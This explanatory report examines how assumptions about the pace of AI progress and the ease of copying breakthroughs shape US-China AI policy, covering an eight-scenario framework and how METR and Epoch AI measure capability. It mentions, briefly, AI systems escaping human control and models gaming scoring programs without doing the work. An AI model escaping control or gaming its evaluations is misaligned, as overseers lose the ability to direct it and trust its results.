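# Assumptions about the pace of AI progress and the replicability of breakthroughs, and how they change policy

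## What is being assumed about speed and copying

Anyone planning for artificial intelligence (AI) has to make assumptions about how fast the most capable systems will improve, and about how soon and how cheaply others will be able to match the leading developer. Plans seldom state these assumptions, but controls on chip exports, secrecy around new models and subsidies for selling AI abroad all depend on both. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that every confident policy argument about AI rests on hidden assumptions of this kind. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government.

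In June 2026 the US government had to decide whether to keep powerful new AI models out of general circulation. The Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about cyber risk. According to *Model Panic*, an R Street Institute essay in favour of open release, both were down worldwide for 18 days. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected that the restrictions put the American lead over China at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

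Sullivan and Feldman construct eight scenarios by varying the pace of AI progress, the difficulty of copying breakthroughs, and China's strategy. If progress is fast and copying is hard, a developer that holds back a model for a year has no rival with anything like it during that time, and a year's lead is large because capability is growing quickly. In their scenario where China is also racing and superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans) is within reach, the United States considers secrecy more typical of military programmes. If progress levels off and rivals can copy a breakthrough in weeks, secrecy protects a small advantage for a short time, while customers abroad buy from whoever will sell to them. Sullivan and Feldman conclude that secrecy "would offer little return" in this case and that the better policy may be to release safe versions openly or license them widely.

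If progress is fast and copying is easy, a breakthrough will not stay secret, but even a brief head start might be worth having, and Sullivan and Feldman would focus on hardening the country's defences. If progress is bounded and copying is hard, a breakthrough can be kept secret but is worth less, and they rank getting American systems into wide use above guarding them.

### Pace

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached at a given time. The public frontier counts only released models. It can trail the true frontier because companies use models internally for months before releasing them, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes. Pace is how much the frontier advances per unit of calendar time, on a stated measure.

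Any estimate of the pace of AI progress has to state its measure, because the pace differs from one measure to another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that scale, the scores of the most capable models have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

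Acceleration is a rise in the pace of progress. The move from 6 points a year to 14 was an acceleration, but the climb since then has been linear, so it is fast progress without acceleration. The distinction is easier to miss on a measure that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts its doubling time in software engineering at about four months. If models go from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks and then to eight-hour tasks at that rate, the gain in hours grows at every step but the doubling time is constant. This is steady exponential growth, and it would become acceleration if the doubling time fell to three months. The usual reason for expecting such a fall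 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if model performance keeps rising predictably with scale. Such a date depends on how far away the milestone is as well as on the pace of progress. Two analysts who both accept a pace of 14 points a year will differ by three years if one puts the threshold 28 points above today's best model and the other puts it 70 points above. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau for an extended period, which combines pace, acceleration and destination in one question. Someone who expects steady, rapid improvement without acceleration or a plateau does not clearly fit either answer, although Sullivan and Feldman allow that each of their axes could be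 a spectrum.

The pace of AI progress also differs from the speed of AI adoption. Axios reported a surge in the use of Chinese open models in mid-2026 and attributed it to customers trying to spend less. Usage can shift for that reason even in a month when no developer's best model has improved.

### Replicability

Replicability is how soon, and at what cost, other actors can match a capability after the first actor reaches it. The leader is the actor at the frontier, and a follower is an actor trying to catch up. Either may be a country, a company or a group that gives its models away. Fast replication is not always cheap. A follower might have to spend far more to match a breakthrough in three months than in two years.

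Replicating an AI breakthrough is broader than reproducing a scientific result, which means rerunning a published experiment by the published method to see whether the same finding comes out. AI developers trying to match a breakthrough often have no published method to follow, but they can manage without one because only the capability has to match. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Anthropic let only a small number of organisations use it. Within weeks, according to the R Street Institute, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code without copying Mythos, by running several older, freely available models in parallel. R Street concludes that restricting a model does not contain the capability. The episode is too limited to support that conclusion, because it concerns one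 skill and the firms were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws.

Replication can also happen without adoption. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scores higher on Epoch AI's index than either of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, released four months earlier. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, perhaps with some exaggeration, that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. Conversely, a country whose hospitals and ministries all run on foreign models has adopted AI thoroughly but may be unable to build any of it.

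### What goes into a model, and how followers get it

AI progress has four main inputs. Compute is the computing power, from chips, data centres and electricity, that developers use to train models and then to run them. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country has an advantage. Algorithms are the designs and training procedures that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Data is the text, code, images and worked problems that models learn from, some of it now generated by other models. Skilled people find better algorithms, choose the data and keep large training runs from failing.

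How easily a follower can replicate a breakthrough depends partly on which input produced it. A single researcher can take an idea to another laboratory, but a follower that lacks data centres has to build them, power them and fill them with chips. A clever training trick and a tenfold increase in compute may raise a benchmark score by the same amount, but the extra compute may be much harder for a follower to match. Segal estimates that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI, and China had 15%. Talent is distributed differently, because although the United States attracts the most talented researchers, China trains close to half of the top tier.

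Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a trailing laboratory can try to make up for a shortage of compute: improve algorithms and data faster than richer laboratories do, replicate their innovations, or use their models, for instance by training on the models' outputs. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking the frontier, since the other two mainly help a laboratory catch up.

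Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced one called Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can have such a model's capability for the cost of running it, without knowing how to train one. Users can also adapt it to their needs and remove its guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026).

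Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the simplest version, the follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. scaling01 would also count using the stronger model only to grade the weaker one's work. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, though it is unclear how much the laboratories gained. Outsiders must be able to query a model to distil it, so withholding the model prevents distillation, but independent rediscovery remains possible.

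### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

When people say that one actor is "behind" another, they can mean any of three quantities. Suppose a leader scores 160 points on some index and gains 2 points a month, while a follower scores 148 and gains 1.5. The capability gap is the current difference between them, 12 points. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, which is six months at 2 points a month. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped improving, which is eight months at 1.5 points a month.

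| | Today | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's level | 160 | 184 |
| Follower's level | 148 | 166 |
| Capability gap | 12 points | 18 points |
| Lag | 6 months | 9 months |
| Catch-up time | 8 months | 12 months |

When both paces are steady, the lag is the gap divided by the leader's pace, and the catch-up time is the gap divided by the follower's pace. They are equal only if the leader and follower move at the same pace. Neither is the time the follower would need to draw level with a leader that keeps moving, and in this example the follower never draws level.

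When progress accelerates, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. Suppose the leader's pace doubles today to 4 points a month, and the follower retraces the leader's path six months behind. In six months, the leader will be at 184 and the follower at 160. The lag will still be six months, but the gap will have doubled to 24 points. An assumption about copying therefore means little without one about pace.

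Published comparisons mix these quantities, so the gap between models can look very different depending on which figure a reader sees. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model, at 60, was nine points ahead. The R Street Institute put GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models.

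The size of the gap also depends on the date from which it is counted. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027 and calls this a forward-looking gap of 11 months, counting from that model's release in April 2026. The same projection gives a catch-up time of a little under eight months if the count starts with the July release of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time.

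"Catching up" may also mean drawing level with a leader that keeps improving, which can take far longer than copying a single advance. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two figures are compatible if Yao meant drawing level with the US as it continues to advance.

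### Assumptions and forecasts

The most useful definition of an assumption comes from *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND study for the US Army by Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993). They define it as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies" an organisation's current operations or plans. They deliberately left out whether the assertion is true, because planners disagree about which assertions are facts and which are judgments, and the plan depends on the assertion either way. Planners may also not notice that they are making an assumption. For example, a 1991 Army concept relied on the United States having at least parity with any enemy in long-range weapons, which the planners had not recognised as an assumption.

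Dewar and colleagues test whether an assumption is important by negating it and asking whether the plan would have to change significantly. In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most "load-bearing", and asks separately which of them are vulnerable to future events.

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, whether or not any plan depends on it. In Dewar's example, a plan to have dinner on a restaurant patio assumes good weather. If a forecast puts the chance of rain at 30%, the plan still depends on good weather, but the diner now knows how much risk it carries. A forecast can also serve as a signpost, an observation named in advance that would show an assumption is failing. For example, the diner might decide to move the table indoors if the morning forecast is for rain.

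People can reasonably plan around something they think improbable. Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to prepare for the most dangerous of their eight worlds even if they do not think it the most likely. Under US joint military doctrine, which Marshall quotes, commanders treat assumptions as true when facts are missing so that planning can continue, but challenge any that look unrealistic. Holland Michel (2023) takes much the same view of AI policy in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, arguing that assumptions are unavoidable but do harm once people stop considering contrary evidence. One of the paper's own counterpoints, that AI could remain ineffectual for certain applications "for many years to come", is also an assumption about pace and needs the same scrutiny.

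If the restrictions disputed in June 2026 were meant to deny rivals a cyber capability, they depended on the assumption that no rival would have a comparable one before the restrictions ended. Axios reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in that field. If those evaluations were right, the assumption was false from the start. A delay meant to give defenders time to repair their software depends on a different assumption, that they can find and fix flaws before attackers with other models exploit them. Sacks's objection assumes that China is close enough for a short delay to endanger the lead. With a lag of seven months, a single shutdown of 18 days uses up less than a tenth of the margin, but a policy that delayed every new model by several months could use up most of it.

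## Eight combinations of assumptions and the strategies they favour

Sullivan and Feldman described eight scenarios, or worlds, in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions. The questions are whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence, whether rivals will find it easy to catch up after a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

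They call the alternative to superintelligence "bounded and jagged" intelligence. Progress is bounded if it runs into limits, at least for a while. It is jagged if systems excel at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgment, creativity or some kinds of physical work. Such AI would still have impressive military, scientific and economic uses.

Catching up is easy if rivals can steal a model's weights, distil the model, or train a comparable one on older hardware. It is hard if the capability depends on proprietary chips, unusual datasets and experienced staff.

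China is racing if Beijing funds enormous training runs and laboratories that compete for the frontier. It is not racing if it concentrates on adoption and waits to reproduce American advances, perhaps training an occasional large model to signal progress. Sullivan and Feldman accept that Chinese institutions may not follow a single plan, but they expect the country as a whole to roughly follow one pattern or the other. They single out China because it is the main American competitor at the frontier, and would add other countries if that changed.

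| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Strategy favoured for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise public resources for the frontier, guard it with near-military secrecy, seek restraint with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down where safety requires it, give allies secure access |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI-enabled attacks while staying at the frontier |
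| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others, and spread American systems |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry steadily, get American systems into wide use before Chinese ones |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity, offer partners selective access |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance American systems abroad, open or license safe versions, keep up with Chinese innovation |
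| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure, let expected revenue guide investment |

### Superintelligence, hard copying and a racing China

World 1 calls for the most drastic programme, which is justified only if all three answers hold. Superintelligence raises the stakes because a system that improves itself and makes discoveries in other fields would bring military, economic and scientific advantages at once, so even a narrow lead might be decisive. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan said that the first country to get there would not quite take everything but would take "a heck of a lot".

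When a breakthrough is hard to copy, the country that funded it keeps the benefit for the years a rival needs to assemble the necessary chips, data and expertise. This favours concentrating money on the frontier. Secrecy is still needed to keep copying hard, because a thief who takes the weights gets the finished capability without repeating the training. Sullivan and Feldman would therefore protect weights, training data and data centres against theft and sabotage, and tighten export controls as far as the United States can enforce them.

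The urgency depends on whether China is racing. If it is not, the other two premises lead to World 2, where the United States needs no emergency mobilisation and can slow down for safety without losing first place. If China is racing, they think Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", perhaps under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad authority over industry for national defence. They leave open whether to organise it as one central project, which would be easier to secure, or as several competing laboratories, which might succeed sooner by trying different approaches in parallel.

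Talks with China also become urgent in this world, because fast-moving autonomous systems could interact in ways that neither side foresees. An agreement on mutual restraint might hold development back until safety systems catch up. Sullivan and Feldman expect any such agreement to be fragile, since compliance would be hard to verify and a side that cheated might gain a lasting lead. RAND also modelled the choice to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The model suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks.

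If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from doing the same. Sullivan and Feldman raise this question without answering it. A rival that expected to be stopped would have a strong reason to sabotage the American project before it succeeded.

Much of the reasoning behind World 1 was already influential in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT's release, US policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got it first permanent dominance. Policy then focused on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. Sullivan told PBS that the heads of major American laboratories are among those who think we are already in World 1.

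AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* objects that one country can pull far ahead only if it has a breakthrough it can defend, and that Chinese laboratories have tended to trail by months. That short lag is good evidence about copying so far, but weaker evidence about World 1, whose advocates expect recursive self-improvement to change the pattern.

### The same race with easy copying

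In World 3, superintelligence is still within reach and China is still racing, but others can quickly reproduce whatever the leader builds. These may include rogue states and non-state groups as well as China. The United States can no longer plan on being the only country with superintelligence, so its power grids, laboratories and armed forces have to withstand attacks by others who have it. Easy copying therefore favours resilience, because good defences remain useful after the United States loses its lead.

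Sullivan and Feldman think it is too risky for the United States to let someone else pay for the breakthrough and then copy it. Even a short period in which only China had superintelligence would leave the United States exposed, and if progress compounds, the first country to reach it also gets a head start on the next advance. They would have the United States race defensively, keeping up frontier research and matching each advance with new protection.

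Paying for this would be difficult. A single national champion adds little security when rivals soon have whatever it builds, and private investors may withdraw if they see imitation wiping out profits. Sullivan and Feldman still want research spending to stay high, which implies the government would have to cover more of it.

Sullivan and Feldman think a restraint agreement with China would still be hard to enforce here, but more viable than in World 1 because both governments would see the danger of uncontrolled proliferation. Easy copying also lowers the reward for cheating, since a government that cheated would soon lose its advantage. But an agreement between two governments achieves less if many others can build the same technology, so Sullivan and Feldman also favour working with allies and China to keep it from irresponsible actors.

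Sullivan told PBS that it is "totally credible" that following an innovation will be much easier than many people expect, and cited what American laboratories say about distillation. But ending distillation might not make copying hard. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House of Representatives committee, says that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own. Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls could still gain time if copying is easy because of theft or distillation, but would be nearly useless if China had its own supply of comparable hardware.

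### Bounded progress with easy copying

In World 7, China is still racing and breakthroughs are still easy to copy, but there is no superintelligence. A better model then gives only a small and brief advantage, but a position in other countries' economies can last longer. A ministry that runs its services on one supplier's data centres and networks will not replace them every time a competitor's model improves, so the first supplier to get established has an advantage.

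Sullivan and Feldman therefore want to make the spread of American AI central to foreign policy. They would give more money and a wider remit to the Development Finance Corporation, a US government agency that invests in projects abroad, so it could help American and allied firms build data centres, networks and systems suited to each region. They fear that Chinese systems, if adopted instead, could be used to extract data, monitor communications and run influence operations. Openly releasing safe models would also help American AI spread.

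The United States would still have to innovate at least as fast as China to avoid falling behind in cybersecurity, biosecurity and military technology. If China were not racing, as in World 8, that reason for public spending would be weaker. The contest would then resemble the one over 5G networks, which depended on deployment and scale.

Some of this contest is already under way. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, told a Harvard audience that China had acquired, scaled up and cheaply exported 5G equipment, drones and solar panels in the same way, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in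 AI Development* (2026).

Chan's account also gives some reason to doubt how long early adoption lasts. Meta's Llama models were the industry standard for open models until Qwen overtook them in popularity. When easy copying produces several free models of similar quality, developers can switch between them, so a widely adopted model is less likely to keep its users. The argument for being first is stronger for data centres and networks than for models.

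### Whether China is racing

The evidence on the third question conflicts. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI to raise productivity in manufacturing, health care, research and government. Chinese companies, with some exceptions, put more effort into efficient models, adoption and robotics. The spending figures fit this account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and platform companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

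Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reaches the opposite conclusion. It traces AGI from local government programmes that began in 2020 to a national plan of August 2025, which tied AGI-linked targets to China's modernisation goals. It also describes frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as mutually reinforcing parts of one strategy. If that is right, "racing" and "not racing" are poor categories for China, because it could be pursuing breakthroughs and adoption at the same time.

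Low spending also does not show whether China wants to race. Chan attributes China's approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A country that wants to race but lacks the chips will spend about as much as one that does not want to race. Their spending would diverge only when more chips became available, and China is working hard to make them. Chan compares its drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the Manhattan Project.

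Sullivan's later writing leans towards the view that China competes in a different way. In *The Tech High Ground*, which is about technology in general, Sullivan (2026) argues that China has centred its strategy on production, scale and control of critical inputs, while the United States has concentrated on breakthroughs. Sullivan also writes that the contest "has no end date", which is hard to reconcile with the finish line in World 1.

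Even if China is not racing now, Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence. Worlds 2 and 4 could therefore turn into Worlds 1 and 3 just when the American lead is most valuable, so a strategy designed for Worlds 2 and 4 needs a plan for that change.

### How well the framework holds up

Sullivan and Feldman suggest assigning probabilities to cover the cases between their paired answers. They concede that the questions are connected, because Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is improving and how hard it thinks catching up will be.

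The connection can change the odds. If an analyst thinks superintelligence, hard copying and a racing China are each 50% likely, and the three are independent, each of the eight worlds has a probability of 12.5%. If China is instead 90% likely to race once superintelligence is within reach, the probability of World 1 rises to 22.5% and that of World 2 falls to 2.5%, even though the analyst's views about the technology have not changed.

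A harder problem is that Sullivan and Feldman tie a decisive lead to superintelligence. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), modelled two economies that use AGI to compete and tracked the gaps between them in technology quality, adoption and hardware. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying parameters, some early leads faded and others grew into lasting dominance. Recursive self-improvement was enough to produce dominance but was not necessary. Wide use of AI could also generate data that improved the technology and profits that paid for hardware the follower could not match.

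Sytsma's result makes it risky to assume that a lead matters less whenever recursive self-improvement is absent. The model assumes AGI that can fully replace human labour, so the result does not show that modest AI would be decisive. Such AGI falls between superintelligence and bounded intelligence, and it does not fit clearly into any of the eight worlds.

The framework also does not separately account for the time it takes to turn AI into national power. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that armies and economies need time to reorganise around a new technology, and that the policy debate changes if the effects on national power are ten or more years away. A policy's long-term drawbacks could then appear before the benefits of a lead. Someone could accept World 1's answers to all three questions and still doubt that a crash programme makes sense this decade.

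Policy can move a country from one world to another. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge this, "at least on the margins", and give export controls as an example. The effect of the controls may even reverse over time. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also spurred China to build its own chip industry, which would make catching up easier later. Sullivan disputes that the controls spurred this effort, because Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top priority before the United States imposed them.

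All eight strategies serve American aims, as Sullivan and Feldman openly say. They define success as national security, broad prosperity and democratic values at home and among allies, along with a continuing advantage over China. They recognise that other countries would be uneasy about sole American control of superintelligence. Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad* asks why an American victory should not also cause concern, citing the Trump administration's use of force abroad. A government with no frontier laboratory might rank the worlds differently. Bounded progress and easy copying would give it a choice of cheap suppliers, but would make a lead least valuable to Washington.

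Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, is the most serious difficulty because it can reverse the advice. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, building it first in World 1 brings disaster sooner. The Harvard Crimson reported that Sullivan made a similar point in October 2026, when he rejected Senator Ted Cruz's preference for American killer robots over Chinese ones. Sullivan and Feldman discuss the danger in several of the superintelligence worlds and suggest that a later version of the framework might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence.

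They give loss of control less weight if progress is bounded, and in World 5 they would shift attention from it to misuse. But jagged systems may be far better at hacking than at judgment, and such a system could escape control without being superintelligent. Loss of control is therefore a risk in all eight worlds, even if it is greatest in the first four.

China's government and many senior American officials have rejected calls to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, whereas President Trump has dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy". A Carnegie Endowment scholar told CBS that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Sullivan said in October that China was not ready for an agreement on pacing,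 which means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it.

### Choosing a policy without knowing the world

Sullivan and Feldman do not say which world is most likely. They want policymakers to choose the world they believe in as a base case and check whether each major policy makes sense there. Sullivan and Feldman then want them to look at the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World 1, and ask what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes. The resulting strategy follows the base case but hedges against the dangerous alternatives.

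If a hedge such as a security programme costs 10 units in every world and prevents a loss of 200 in World 1 alone, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when World 1 is more than 5% likely. An analyst who firmly believes in World 7 could still support it. The same analyst might oppose a full national mobilisation, which costs far more and would be harder to undo.

To choose among hedges, Sullivan and Feldman ask which policies work in several worlds, which can be reversed, and which would do damage if the base case proved false. Compute, energy, basic research, talent, manufacturing and alliances help in most of their worlds, though to different degrees. Open release is much harder to reverse than secrecy, because a developer that publishes weights in the belief that it is in World 7 cannot recall them. A government that restricts a model because it believes in World 1 can lift the restriction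 later, but the restriction can still do lasting harm if foreign customers build their infrastructure around another supplier in the meantime.

Other RAND researchers have looked for policies that depend less on predicting the future correctly. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and identifies "no-regret" steps to begin with. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) gives priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly through resilience and defences against AI-enabled military threats. It proposes neither trying to win the race nor restricting its pace. This strategy is close to the advice for World 3, but it would be adopted without waiting to learn whether World 3's assumptions hold.

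Policymakers can't keep every option open indefinitely, because some expire. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower that acted while the economic gap was small got much better results than one that waited. Once recursive self-improvement had taken hold, intervention generally did little. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, with intelligence agencies tracking frontier progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment so that officials can change course. This works only if officials get evidence that the world has changed early enough for a new policy to make a difference.

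## How the speed of AI progress is measured

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is a chart by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell from ordinary benchmark scores how much human work a model could do.

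### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. The easiest take a person a few seconds. One of the harder tasks, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, without losing any of the tool's functions (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

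METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

Next, the model attempts each task six times, with tools that let it write and run code. METR checks the runs for cheating, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results to describe how quickly success falls off. The curve can be written as

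P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task.

Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

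Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, this exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

A doubling time of d days means that the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

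| Period or version | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR published the first three trends with Time Horizon 1.1, an expanded version of its task suite. The latest figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update.

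When a doubling time is short, small differences in it greatly change annual growth. A doubling time of 105 days gives growth of about 11 times a year, while 89 days gives about 17 times. METR's confidence interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, or from about elevenfold to fivefold growth a year.

The choice of tasks also changes the trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An analyst who saw only the two doubling times might have concluded that AI progress had sped up.

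### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had too few. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

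Ordinary benchmarks become less useful for measuring progress as scores approach the maximum. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Later models had little room to improve, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and models cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A saturated benchmark can therefore make AI progress seem to have stalled even when models are still improving.

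Longer tasks would help METR, but they are expensive. At its minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside the weeks needed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more. The times for the rest are estimates, so the chart is least certain for the most capable models.

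METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

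Requiring a higher success rate gives much shorter horizons. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for reliable work, and points out that METR's older tasks were still hard enough to test Mythos Preview at 80%. The model's 80% horizon was about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a k of 1 in the formula above. If k fell to 0.5, a model with the same 16-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of one hour. The two horizons can therefore grow at different rates if k changes, though METR has found very similar trends for both.

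### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids depending on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test together. Its basic equation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test, as the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out. If an old model and a newer one both took an early benchmark, and the newer one and the latest both took a harder benchmark, the method can place all three on one scale.

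Index points do not convert to percentage points on a test at a fixed rate. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1. A model at 140 would score 50%. A gain of 14 points, a year's progress at the current pace, would raise the score to 80%, but another 14 would raise it only to 94%. The index can keep rising steadily while scores on each benchmark level off, provided harder benchmarks replace the old ones.

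The size of a point on the index is a convention, so comparisons make it easier to understand. In other units, Epoch AI has also reported an average yearly gain at the frontier of about 0.6, as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Among models that METR tested, about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth, which is close to METR's own trend since 2023. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

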